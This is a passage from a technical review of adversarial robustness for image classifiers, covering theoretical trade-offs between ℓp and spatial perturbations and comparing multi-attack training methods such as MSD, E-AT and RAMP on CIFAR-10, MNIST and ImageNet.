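Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, used this duality to advise designers. They build on a proof that training a linear classifier against worst-case noise is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the weights. The right penalty is the ℓ∞ norm of the weights if the ℓ1 norm limits the noise, which makes the weights nearly equal, and the ℓ1 norm if the ℓ∞ norm limits the noise, which sets many of them to zero.

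Their examples are spam filters and detectors of malicious PDF files. A spammer wants to change as few words as possible, so the realistic attack is sparse. Among the penalties they compared, the ℓ∞ penalty kept detection rates highest as the attacker changed more words or PDF keywords. But with equal weights, the filter has to use every feature, which takes time and memory on a phone. Demontis and colleagues therefore mix the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ penalties, giving up some security for a classifier with fewer non-zero weights.

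Galloway and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s and attacked them with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. The error rate under attack was 43% with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights and 64% with an equally weighted ℓ2 penalty. Both classifiers misclassified about 4% of clean images. The researchers still preferred the ℓ2 penalty and warned that judging a defence by one such score "rewards overfitting a particular threat model".

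For small enough changes to its input, a neural network is approximately linear, with its gradient in place of w. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, uses the same duality to derive the best small attack on a network. For an ℓ∞ budget, this attack changes every pixel by the full amount allowed, in the direction of the gradient's sign.

*TaFD* (2026) extends the argument to changes of colour. A network is unaffected by small colour changes if its gradient has no component in the directions that alter colour. Under the theorem's assumptions, such a network needs a larger gradient in the remaining directions to keep the classes apart, which makes it more sensitive to ℓp noise. For example, suppose two classes differ by 1 in a colour feature and by 1 in a shape feature. A boundary that uses both features can be 0.71 away from each class in ℓ2 distance, but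 one that uses only shape can be only 0.5 away.

### Mutually exclusive perturbations

The limit for linear classifiers might not apply to a classifier with a curved boundary. Tramèr and Boneh's theorems therefore cover every classifier, though only for particular data.

The 2019 paper calls two types of change mutually exclusive perturbations if every classifier's average error rate under the two attacks is at least 1/C, where C is the number of classes. With two classes this is one half, the error rate of a classifier that always gives the same answer. With ten classes the definition requires an average error of only 10%, although a constant answer would be wrong 90% of the time. The definition therefore describes a total conflict only with two classes, as in both theorems.

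The first theorem uses Tsipras and colleagues' task from 2018, in which one strong feature usually matches the label y and many weak features each have a mean of ηy. It states that an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 2η and an ℓ1 attack with a budget of 2 are mutually exclusive, meaning that no classifier's average accuracy under the two attacks can exceed 50%. Union accuracy can't exceed 50% either, because an attacker who can choose between the attacks for each input does at least as well as the average.

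The proof needs only two simple changes to the input:

- Within the ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can make every weak feature point to the other class, as in Tsipras and colleagues' proof. The strong feature stays as it was.
- Within the ℓ1 budget, an attacker can flip the strong feature between +1 and −1. The weak features stay as they were.

After the first change, an example of class +1 has a strong feature that looks like class +1 and weak features that look like class −1. An example of class −1 looks exactly the same after the second change. A classifier should answer +1 for the first example and −1 for the second, but it can't tell them apart, so the more often it is right about one, the more often it is wrong about the other.

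The two accuracies therefore add up to exactly 100% for any classifier. The table shows this for the version of the task used earlier, where the strong feature is right 95% of the time, there are 10,000 weak features, and η is 0.03.

| Classifier | Accuracy after the ℓ∞ change (%) | Accuracy after the ℓ1 change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong feature | 95 | 5 |
| Averages the weak features | 0.1 | 99.9 |
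| Always answers +1 | 50 | 50 |

This is a strict conservation law, but it covers only these two fixed changes. Real attackers can do better by leaving alone the examples that the classifier already gets wrong. The first classifier's accuracy under the best ℓ1 attack is 0% instead of 5%, so its total falls to 95%. For worst-case attacks, the theorem gives an upper limit on the total accuracy.

The conflict arises because each attack is small in one norm and large in the other. Flipping all the weak features takes a change of 0.06 in each, but the changes together have an ℓ1 norm of 600. Flipping the strong feature has an ℓ1 norm of 2, but even pushing it past zero takes a change of more than 1, over 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. Tramèr and Boneh note that the argument extends to other pairs of dual norms, except ℓ2 paired with itself.

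The conflict also depends on the attack budgets. In another version of the task, Tramèr and Boneh lower the ℓ∞ budget from 2η to 1.5η and raise the ℓ1 budget from 2 to 3. They describe a classifier that adds up the weak features and gives a fixed bonus to the class indicated by the strong feature. Because the bonus is fixed, an attacker gains nothing by pushing the strong feature further once its sign has changed. This classifier has about 99% clean accuracy and at least 65% union accuracy. No linear classifier can exceed 50% union accuracy in this version, so a nonlinear boundary avoids part of the conflict here.

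### Rotations and translations

The second theorem pairs ℓ∞ attacks with small rotations and shifts of the image. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about a tenth of the image's width, and searched a grid of combinations for one that fooled the network. The accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 93% to 3%. Grid search worked much better than following the gradient, because the loss has many small peaks where a gradient-based attack gets stuck. The researchers described robustness to pixel changes and to spatial changes as "largely orthogonal".

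For the theorem, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features of the artificial task on a grid, like pixels. The weak features all have the same distribution, so moving them makes no difference. A rotation or shift can only move the strong feature to one of N positions. For example, shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions. The strong feature is now a noisy number close to +1 or −1, so it can be hidden among the others.

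A classifier that ignores all N positions resists rotations but must use weak features, which an ℓ∞ attacker can flip. Using the strong feature instead protects against ℓ∞ attacks but leaves the classifier vulnerable to rotations, which can move that feature. Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier's average error rate across the two attacks is at least one half minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N.

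The proof must show that a rotation can make the strong feature seem to point to the wrong class, as the ℓ1 attacker did before. The attacker first swaps the strong feature with the value at a random one of the N allowed positions. One unusual value among many noisy ones is hard to notice, so the result looks almost like an input with no strong feature. An input whose strong feature pointed to the wrong class would look almost the same after such a swap. The attacker can therefore undo the swap as if it had started from that input, by moving a value that suits the wrong class into the strong feature's place. Together, the two swaps still move the strong feature to one of the N allowed positions, and the rest follows the proof of the first theorem.

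With 49 positions and at least 200 weak features, Tramèr and Boneh give one classifier with less than 10% error under the ℓ∞ attack and another with less than 10% under rotations and shifts. They estimate numerically that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

These attackers choose the worst rotation for each image, but objects in real photographs are often tilted by chance. In *Can we have it all?* (2021), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues proved a related trade-off for random rotations. They took the pattern of the weak features' signs from an error-correcting code, so that rotating the pattern changes it in many places. A classifier tuned to upright inputs then has at least 97% accuracy on them but at most 85% on rotated ones. Their bound on accuracy under rotation, for a given accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, has the same form as Tsipras and colleagues' bound.

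Kamath and colleagues also found the pattern in trained networks, on image sets including CIFAR-10. The share of predictions that survived an ℓ∞ attack fell steadily as they trained networks on larger random rotations, and the share that survived a random rotation fell as they trained against larger ℓ∞ budgets. Networks trained first for one kind of robustness and then for the other largely lost the first. Raising the difficulty of both together gave a better balance, so at least part of the lost robustness depended on the order of training.

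### How the 2019 experiments worked

Tramèr and Boneh extended adversarial training to several attacks in two ways. Both run every attack on each training image. The "max" method then trains only on whichever attacked version has the highest loss, which targets union accuracy. The "avg" method trains on all the attacked versions, which targets average accuracy.

They also needed a faster ℓ1 attack. Under an ℓ1 budget, standard projected gradient descent changes only one feature at each step, because the steepest direction is the single feature with the largest gradient. Their attack, SLIDE, changes a chosen percentage of the features at each step, picking those with the largest gradients, and then scales the change back to fit the budget.

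The CIFAR-10 budgets were 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 2000/255, or about 7.8, for ℓ1. Tramèr and Boneh tested each network on 1,000 images, so chance could shift a typical score by about three percentage points either way.

They compared the results with a best possible union accuracy, equal to the score of the weaker specialist. To reach it, one network would have to match the weaker specialist on that specialist's attack and make no additional errors on the others. This benchmark depends on how well the specialists were trained, so better training could raise it.

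### CIFAR-10: some robustness carries over

The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both, "avg" | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Both, "max" | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

The best network trained on both attacks had a union accuracy of 61.1%, compared with a best possible 66.2%. This network was 5.3 points behind the ℓ∞ specialist under ℓ∞ attack and 3.7 points behind the ℓ1 specialist under ℓ1 attack. Tramèr and Boneh take this as evidence of the trade-off in their theorems.

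But the table also shows that robustness to one attack can bring robustness to the other. The network trained only against ℓ1 attacks scored 53.4% under ℓ∞ attack, while the undefended network scored 0%. No defended network did worse than the undefended one under either attack, and the only loss of accuracy was on clean images.

The linear inequality suggests why this can happen. If adversarial training moves the boundary farther away in ℓ2 distance, the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 distances can both grow. The budgets may also explain why ℓ1 training carried over better than ℓ∞ training. The ℓ1 attacker can change about eight numbers from 0 to 1, which moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 2.8, while the ℓ∞ attacker can move it only about 0.9. Training against the larger movement may protect against the smaller one more than the reverse.

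Both networks trained on two attacks reached 100% accuracy on their training images under both attacks, so the shortfall appeared only on new images. Yang and colleagues later found a similar gap between training and new images for a single attack. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorized more because they failed to learn features that resist both attacks.

The results for ℓ∞ attacks combined with rotations and shifts were similar. The "max" network had a union accuracy of 65.7%, compared with a best possible 71.0%. Training against ℓ∞ attacks alone raised accuracy under rotation only slightly, from 5.9% for the undefended network to about 9%.

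Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, found the opposite on CIFAR-10. Their undefended network scored 25.9% under rotations and shifts, while networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks with TRADES scored 15.5% to 18.5%, a loss in the everyday sense. Because the two studies used different training methods, and Rowe and colleagues searched fewer combinations of rotation and shift, it is unclear whether ℓ∞ training itself makes CIFAR-10 networks more vulnerable to rotation.

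Tramèr and Boneh also describe a simple way to avoid the trade-off in average accuracy on this test. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges. A program could check for these pixels and pass the image to the rotation specialist if it finds them, or to the ℓ∞ specialist if it doesn't. It would match each specialist on that specialist's own attack, for an average of nearly 77%, while the best trained network averaged 73.0%. So a classifier with better average accuracy exists, but training didn't find it. This method would fail for an object that is tilted in the original photograph, and it doesn't guarantee the best possible union accuracy.

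### MNIST: gradient masking

MNIST has simpler images, but resisting several attacks on it was harder. The budgets were 0.3 for ℓ∞, 10 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ only | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| ℓ1 only | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 only | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
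| All three, "avg" | 97.3 | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| All three, "max" | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

Based on the specialists' results, the best possible union accuracy was 71.8%, and the best network reached only 52.4%. Training against either the ℓ∞ or the ℓ1 attack brought almost no robustness to the other. But ℓ∞ training didn't clearly lower accuracy under the ℓ1 attack, since the drop from 12.4% to 12.1% is well within what chance could explain.

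Much of the shortfall comes from gradient masking, caused by the brightness thresholds described earlier. The ℓ∞ specialist scored 66.9% against SLIDE but only 15.0% against an ℓ1 attack that uses no gradients.

The networks trained on all three attacks learned the same thresholds. These helped against ℓ∞ attacks, but they also stopped the gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training from finding harmful changes, so the training had little left to correct. The "max" network scored at least 70% against each gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attack, but adding gradient-free attacks lowered its ℓ2 accuracy to 56.0%.

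The networks trained against only ℓ1 or only ℓ2 attacks did not learn thresholds, which would have lowered their training loss but left them less robust to stronger attacks. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks or using defences with a mathematical guarantee, although both require a lot of computation. The low union accuracy is poor evidence of a limit on what a classifier can achieve on MNIST, because training did not include the attacks that broke the network.

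Training against ℓ∞ attacks, rotations and shifts worked better. The "max" network had a union accuracy of 83.8%, compared with a best possible 91.4%. Most of the loss was under rotation, where it scored 85.6% and the specialist scored 94.6%.

Rowe and colleagues later combined the "max" method with TRADES and reached a union accuracy of 91.3% on MNIST, 2.6 points below their best ℓ∞ specialist. Their attacks differ from those of 2019, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But the smaller gap suggests that the training method caused part of the 2019 gap.

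### Attacks that mix two types

Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who picks one type of change for each image. An attacker could also rotate an image a little and then add some noise. Tramèr and Boneh define an affine attack, which splits a single budget between two types of change. For example, it might use 40% of the allowed rotation and 60% of the allowed noise on one image, and a different split on another.

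For a linear classifier, mixing two kinds of ℓp noise does no more harm than the stronger attack alone, because the mixture's effect on the score is a weighted average of the effects of the two full-strength attacks. A classifier with a curved boundary can be less accurate against the mixture than against the separate attacks. In the version of the task with the smaller ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can use a third of the ℓ1 budget to set the strong feature to zero. The mixture still allows two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget, which is enough to bring the mean of every weak feature to zero. Nothing in the input then depends on the label, so no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy, including the one that had at least 65% union accuracy against the separate attacks.

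Rotation can combine with noise to produce a stronger attack even on a linear classifier, because a small rotation sometimes does as much damage as the largest one allowed and leaves most of the budget for noise. Tramèr and Boneh tested affine attacks on their "max" networks.

| Data and attacks | Union accuracy (%) | Accuracy under affine attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation | 83.8 | 62.6 |
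| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |

Mixing in rotation lowered accuracy by 21 points on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. Mixing the two kinds of noise lowered it by only 3 points, close to what we would expect if the network were almost linear near each image.

Rowe and colleagues object that an attacker has no reason to split one budget between the two attacks, since a rotated picture of a cat still shows a cat after the full amount of faint noise is added. They therefore applied the worst rotation and shift they could find at full strength, followed by a full-strength ℓ∞ attack. The CIFAR-10 network with the best union accuracy, 49.9%, was 14.3% accurate against this combination. A network trained by alternating between ℓ∞ attacks, rotations and the combination reached 35.3%, with a union accuracy of 49.2%.

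They also prove that no linear classifier can get more than 50% accuracy against this combined attack on the artificial task if the strong feature can move to an eighth of all positions. Without an attack, a linear classifier can get over 99% on the same task. The proof doesn't cover neural networks.

### How closely the task resembles images

Tramèr and Boneh use data much simpler than real images, but they suspect that current networks learn superficial patterns that share some properties with the features in the task.

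One clear difference is that the task puts its most reliable information in a single number, while no single pixel in a photograph reveals whether it shows a cat. A cat's outline covers many pixels, so an attacker can't erase it by changing eight numbers in a CIFAR-10 image or by adding a faint haze. People can usually still recognize the cat after either attack, so the earlier argument from human vision applies to both.

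The CIFAR-10 results also differ from what the task would lead us to expect. On the task, a classifier that uses only the strong feature resists the ℓ∞ attack on 95% of examples and the ℓ1 attack on none. On CIFAR-10, the "max" network's average accuracy over the two attacks was 64.1%, and its union accuracy was only three points lower, so on most images it resisted both attacks or neither. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

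Some recent measurements suggest that the conflict is also less symmetrical than the theorem implies. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* examines 21 attacks on CIFAR-10, starting from a network already trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Further training against ℓp attacks improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, a group that includes natural corruptions, but training against most semantic attacks reduced ℓp robustness. The second result is hard to interpret because a network that begins with high ℓ∞ robustness may lose some of it when trained on almost anything else.

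A more direct test is to check whether ℓ1 attacks on images need large changes to a few numbers, as they do on the artificial task. If each feature in the artificial task could change by at most 0.06, an ℓ1 budget of 2 would be almost useless, because it could neither flip the strong feature nor noticeably shift the average of the 10,000 weak ones. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) imposed a cap of this kind on three ℓ1 attacks. They tested ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet, in 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset.

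In every combination, the attack kept at least 95% of its success rate, with a median of 97%, under a cap of 32/255 or less on the change to each number. On ImageNet, one uncapped attack fooled a standard network on 89% of the images the network had classified correctly, and a cap of 4/255 reduced this to 85%. The capped attacks spread their changes over many more pixels within the same limit on total change.

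In ordinary networks, then, ℓ1 attacks can succeed through the kind of small, widespread changes that ℓ∞ attacks use, so the two attacks don't need the separate features they need in the theorem. This fits the CIFAR-10 result that ℓ1 training also protects against ℓ∞ attacks. Adversarially trained networks varied more in how much a cap weakened the attack, so the overlap may shrink once a network is trained to resist one of the two attacks.

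## Training against several attacks at once, 2020 to 2026

Tramèr and Boneh's best CIFAR-10 network was trained with the "max" scheme, which uses whichever attack did the most damage to each image. Its union accuracy was about five points below the weaker specialist's score. Later researchers tried to close that gap with better training methods. Most of these methods defend against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together, so a single network has to match three specialists.

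As in 2019, the weakest specialist's score serves as the ceiling for union accuracy. But a network can come close to this ceiling and still score far below the other specialists or lose a lot of clean accuracy.

### Multi steepest descent

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argued that the "max" scheme searches too narrowly. Each of its attacks starts from the original image and follows its own path, making no use of what the others find. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), replaces them with one attack that can switch between norms at every step:

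1. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
2. Make three candidate changes. The ℓ∞ candidate moves every number by the same small amount in the harmful direction, the ℓ2 candidate follows the gradient itself, and the ℓ1 candidate moves only the numbers with the largest gradients.
3. If a candidate exceeds the budget for its norm, bring it back within that budget.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest loss and repeat from there.

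After a fixed number of steps, the network trains on the result. The three candidates share one gradient calculation, so MSD takes about twice as long as training against a single attack, while the "max" scheme takes nearly three times as long as single-attack training.

On MNIST, MSD reached a union accuracy of 58.4%, about 11 points below the weakest specialist. Tramèr and Boneh's best network had been 19 points below. MSD's clean accuracy was 98.3%, about a point lower than the specialists'. Much of the gain came from less gradient masking, because MSD learned fewer of the brightness thresholds that had kept the 2019 training attacks from finding weaknesses. MSD was also easier to tune, passing 50% union accuracy in about 40% of the training settings that Maini and colleagues tried, while "max" passed 40% in a tenth of them.

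On CIFAR-10 they reported 47.0% for MSD and 34.9% for "max". This 12-point gap disappeared when Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, retrained networks with both methods and tested them with newer attacks. They got 43.9% for MSD and 44.0% for "max", so the earlier "max" network had evidently been poorly trained.

The 2019 experiments also show how a weak specialist can distort the comparison. Maini and colleagues' ℓ1 specialist resisted the gradient-based attack it had trained on, but gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to 7.9%. The MSD network scored 53.0% under the same attacks, so comparing it with that specialist would make it seem to have no ℓ1 shortfall.

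### Training on the two extreme norms

Croce and Hein did not train on ℓ2 attacks. They reasoned from linear classifiers, for which the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary times the ℓ1 distance is at most the square of the ℓ2 distance. If the ℓ∞ distance is at least 8/255 and the ℓ1 distance is at least 12, the ℓ2 distance must be at least √(12 × 8/255), or about 0.6. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, so a linear classifier that resists ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks of those sizes also resists the usual ℓ2 attacks. With a curved boundary, the guaranteed ℓ2 distance falls to about 0.22.

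Neural networks behaved much like the linear case. When Croce and Hein ran the "max" scheme, the ℓ2 attack was almost never the one that did the most damage to an image. They varied the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets while keeping their product fixed, and the ℓ2 robustness of the resulting networks hardly changed.

Extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT) runs only one attack on each batch of images. It picks ℓ1 or ℓ∞ at random, with probabilities proportional to the network's current error rates under the two attacks. If the network gets 60% of images wrong under ℓ∞ attack and 40% under ℓ1 attack, each batch has a 60% chance of getting the ℓ∞ attack. One pass through the training images took 160 seconds with E-AT, compared with 151 for ℓ∞ training alone, 306 for MSD and 466 for "max".

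Croce and Hein also used E-AT to train a finished small ℓ∞ specialist for three more passes. Its accuracy under ℓ1 attack rose from 7.7% to 48.7%, and its union accuracy from 7.7% to 42.2%. Its accuracy under ℓ∞ attack fell from 48.1% to 44.3%, and its clean accuracy fell by one percentage point.

The loss is much larger when the extra training uses only the new attack. After a small ℓ1 specialist trained for three more passes against ℓ∞ attacks alone, its accuracy rose from 22.0% to 44.2% under ℓ∞ attack but fell from 60.3% to 25.4% under ℓ1 attack. Kamath and colleagues had seen a similar loss when they trained networks for rotations and ℓ∞ attacks in turn. Most of the specialist's ℓ1 loss is forgetting, which a training method can avoid by continuing to include the old attack. Forgetting less easily explains the four points that the ℓ∞ specialist lost under E-AT.

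### RAMP

Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, tried to recover those points. They found that an ℓ∞ specialist loses much of its ℓ∞ robustness in the first pass of E-AT, and they added a term to the training loss that discourages this. For each image, RAMP does the following:

1. It makes one altered version with an ℓ∞ attack and another with an ℓ1 attack.
2. It calculates the loss on the more damaging of the two, as "max" does.
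3. If the network still classifies the ℓ∞ version correctly, it adds a penalty for any difference between the network's class probabilities on the two versions.

If the network gives "cat" a probability of 80% on the ℓ∞ version of a cat photograph and 30% on the ℓ1 version, the penalty pushes the probabilities for the ℓ1 version towards those for the ℓ∞ version, which the network already classifies correctly. Jiang and Singh call this logit pairing, after the raw scores (logits) from which a network computes its probabilities. They measure how far one set of probabilities is from the other with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard choice, and weight the penalty by a number λ.

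RAMP's second component is meant to limit the loss of clean accuracy when a network trains from scratch. In each pass, two copies of the network start from the same weights, and one trains on clean images while the other trains on attacked ones. RAMP then compares the two copies' weight changes layer by layer. It keeps a larger share of the clean change the more closely the two changes agree in direction, and discards the clean change if they point in opposing directions. Finally, it adds half of the adversarial change and half of the remaining clean change to the starting weights.

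Jiang and Singh tested this component separately on a network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. Clean and robust accuracy both rose slightly, from 84.2% to 84.5% and from 47.4% to 48.3% respectively.

### The methods on one network

Finding which method comes closest to the specialists requires results with the same network and budgets. The table below gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for PreAct ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, trained from scratch. The budgets are 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT) picks one of the three attacks at random for each batch.

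| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Union shortfall from 48.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ specialist | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 41.8 |
| ℓ2 specialist | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 | 27.2 |
| ℓ1 specialist | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 | 26.0 |
| "Avg" | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 | 8.0 |
| SAT | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 | 7.7 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 5.7 |
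| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 | 4.2 |
| "Max" | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 | 4.1 |
| RAMP, λ = 2 | 82.1 | 45.5 | 66.6 | 48.4 | 44.0 | 4.1 |
| RAMP, λ = 5 | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 | 3.5 |

The RAMP rows come from Jiang and Singh, who used the full AutoAttack ensemble. The rest come from Croce and Hein, who used two of its gradient-based attacks. They had found earlier that these two are enough to measure adversarially trained networks accurately. If the difference matters, it puts RAMP at a slight disadvantage.

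The ℓ∞ specialist has the lowest accuracy against its own attack, 48.1%, and this is the ceiling for union accuracy. The best union accuracy of any specialist is 22.1%, 26 points below that ceiling. "Avg" closes 69% of this gap, E-AT 78%, "max" 84% and RAMP up to 87%. At its higher setting, RAMP has 2.8 points less clean accuracy than the ℓ∞ specialist. "Avg" has slightly more clean accuracy than that specialist, but its union accuracy is 4.5 points below RAMP's.

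Union accuracy has improved little since 2019. RAMP leads a well-trained "max" network by only 0.6 points, and repeated runs of either method vary by about that much. The later methods have improved clean accuracy and training time more. With λ = 2, RAMP matches the union accuracy of "max", has 1.7 points more clean accuracy, and takes about 70% of the training time. E-AT takes about a third of the time, but its union accuracy is 1.6 points lower.

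Differences between implementations of the same method can be larger than differences between methods. On a bigger network, WideResNet-28-10, Croce and Hein reported a union accuracy of 46.4% for E-AT. Jiang and Singh got 44.0% with their own implementation of E-AT on the same network. Their best version of RAMP got 45.8%, which is higher than their own E-AT result but lower than Croce and Hein's.

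Union accuracy also barely reflects a large shortfall on ℓ1. At its higher setting, RAMP is 11.2 points behind the specialist under ℓ1 attack, compared with 2.1 under ℓ∞ and 2.9 under ℓ2. The ℓ1 shortfall has little effect on RAMP's union accuracy because the network already fails on most of the same images under ℓ∞ attack. E-AT's shortfall is more even, at 5.1 points on ℓ∞ and 6.5 on ℓ1.

The seven networks trained on several attacks show something like a waterbed effect. From SAT to RAMP, accuracy under ℓ∞ attack rises from 40.7% to 46.0%, while accuracy under ℓ1 attack falls from 54.0% to 48.3%. The two accuracies add up to between 93 and 96 for all seven networks, but to only 54 for the ℓ∞ specialist and 82 for the ℓ1 specialist, so the sum is not fixed in general. We would expect the seven sums to be this close if all seven methods had come close to the best that this network can do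 with this training data, and differed mainly in which attack they favoured.

### Results that don't belong in the table

Maini and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 figures are left out because they come from older attacks and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255. In the paper on Generalist++, a more recent training method, "union" means an average of two robust accuracies, which can be well above the true union accuracy.

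Wang, Li and Hero (2024), in *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-l_p Attacks*, report 51.4% union accuracy for efficient robust mode connectivity (ERMC). They used an ℓ2 budget of 1, tested with basic gradient attacks, and averaged the outputs of five networks. With a single network they got 41.9%, compared with 41.1% for E-AT. Their table also gives an ℓ∞ specialist 21.9% union accuracy but only 16.6% under ℓ1 attack, which is impossible because union accuracy can't exceed accuracy under any one of the attacks it covers.

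### Changing the budgets

The shortfall depends on the strength of the ℓ∞ attack. Jiang and Singh trained the same small network with RAMP at several ℓ∞ budgets, keeping the ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets at their usual values. At the two lower ℓ∞ budgets, the ℓ1 specialist is the weakest, with 59.5%.

| ℓ∞ budget | RAMP's union accuracy (%) | Weakest specialist (%) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 59.1 | 59.5 | 0.4 |
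| 4/255 | 57.4 | 59.5 | 2.1 |
| 8/255 | 44.0 | 48.1 | 4.1 |

In the first row, the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 already permits everything the ℓ∞ attacker can do, because a change of 2/255 in all 3,072 numbers has an ℓ2 norm of only 0.43. The row therefore can't show whether ℓ∞ and ℓ1 conflict, but it does suggest that a network can resist ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together with almost no loss. A conflict appears only once the ℓ∞ attacker can make changes that the other two can't, and it grows with the ℓ∞ budget.

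With the ℓ2 budget raised to 1.5, E-AT's union accuracy was 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for "max" and 37.1% for RAMP. E-AT's accuracy under ℓ2 attack limited its union accuracy, as expected from the linear argument, which implies ℓ2 robustness only up to about 0.6.

### Converting larger specialists

Training a very large network against three attacks from scratch takes a lot of computation, so researchers have mostly converted existing specialists. The next table is for WideResNet-70-16, a much larger network whose specialists trained on extra images as well as CIFAR-10. E-AT and RAMP both started from the ℓ∞ specialist and trained it for three more passes. The ℓ1 specialist also started from the ℓ∞ specialist, but its three passes were against ℓ1 attacks alone.

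| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ specialist | 90.7 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| ℓ2 specialist | 94.1 | 43.1 | 81.7 | 34.6 | 32.4 |
| ℓ1 specialist | 92.4 | 33.9 | 74.7 | 70.2 | at most 33.9 |
| Converted with E-AT | 89.6 | 54.4 | 76.7 | 58.0 | 51.6 |
| Converted with RAMP | 90.6 | 54.7 | 74.6 | 57.9 | 53.3 |

RAMP's clean accuracy is almost the same as the ℓ∞ specialist's, and its union accuracy is nearly nine points higher than any in the table for the small network. But the specialists improved even more, so the ceiling is now 65.6%, 12.3 points above RAMP's union accuracy.

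Short training accounts for some of this. Converting the small network with RAMP for three passes gave a union accuracy of about 43%, compared with 44.6% after training from scratch. When Jiang and Singh extended the conversion to 15 passes, union accuracy reached 44.9%. Neither they nor Croce and Hein trained the large network against several attacks from scratch, so it is unclear how much of the 12 points would remain.

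Croce and Hein also converted ImageNet networks in a single pass. The best of these, a small vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches), went from 2.7% to 26.7% union accuracy and lost 4.8 points of clean accuracy. The ceiling here is 33.9%, the score of an ℓ1 specialist made from the same network. RAMP reached 29.1% but lost two more points of clean accuracy. On ImageNet, ℓ1 attacks with the usual budget of 255 are the hardest of the three, so the order of difficulty on CIFAR-10 does not hold generally.

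### Choosing attacks and regularizing weights

The methods of 2025 and 2026 change which attack the network trains on, how its weights relate to each other, or how many sets of weights it has. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* takes the first approach. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks from several options and finds out how good each one is only by trying it. Here the options are attacks, and the method extends the idea behind E-AT's sampling rule from two attacks to many more. The paper scores networks by the competitiveness ratio rather than by union accuracy at the budgets above.

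Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, treat each of a network's weights as a random quantity and prove an upper limit on the network's robust error on new images. The limit depends partly on how strongly the weights are correlated. Their method, second-order statistics optimization (S2O), estimates these correlations from the activity of the network's last layer and adds a penalty that reduces them.

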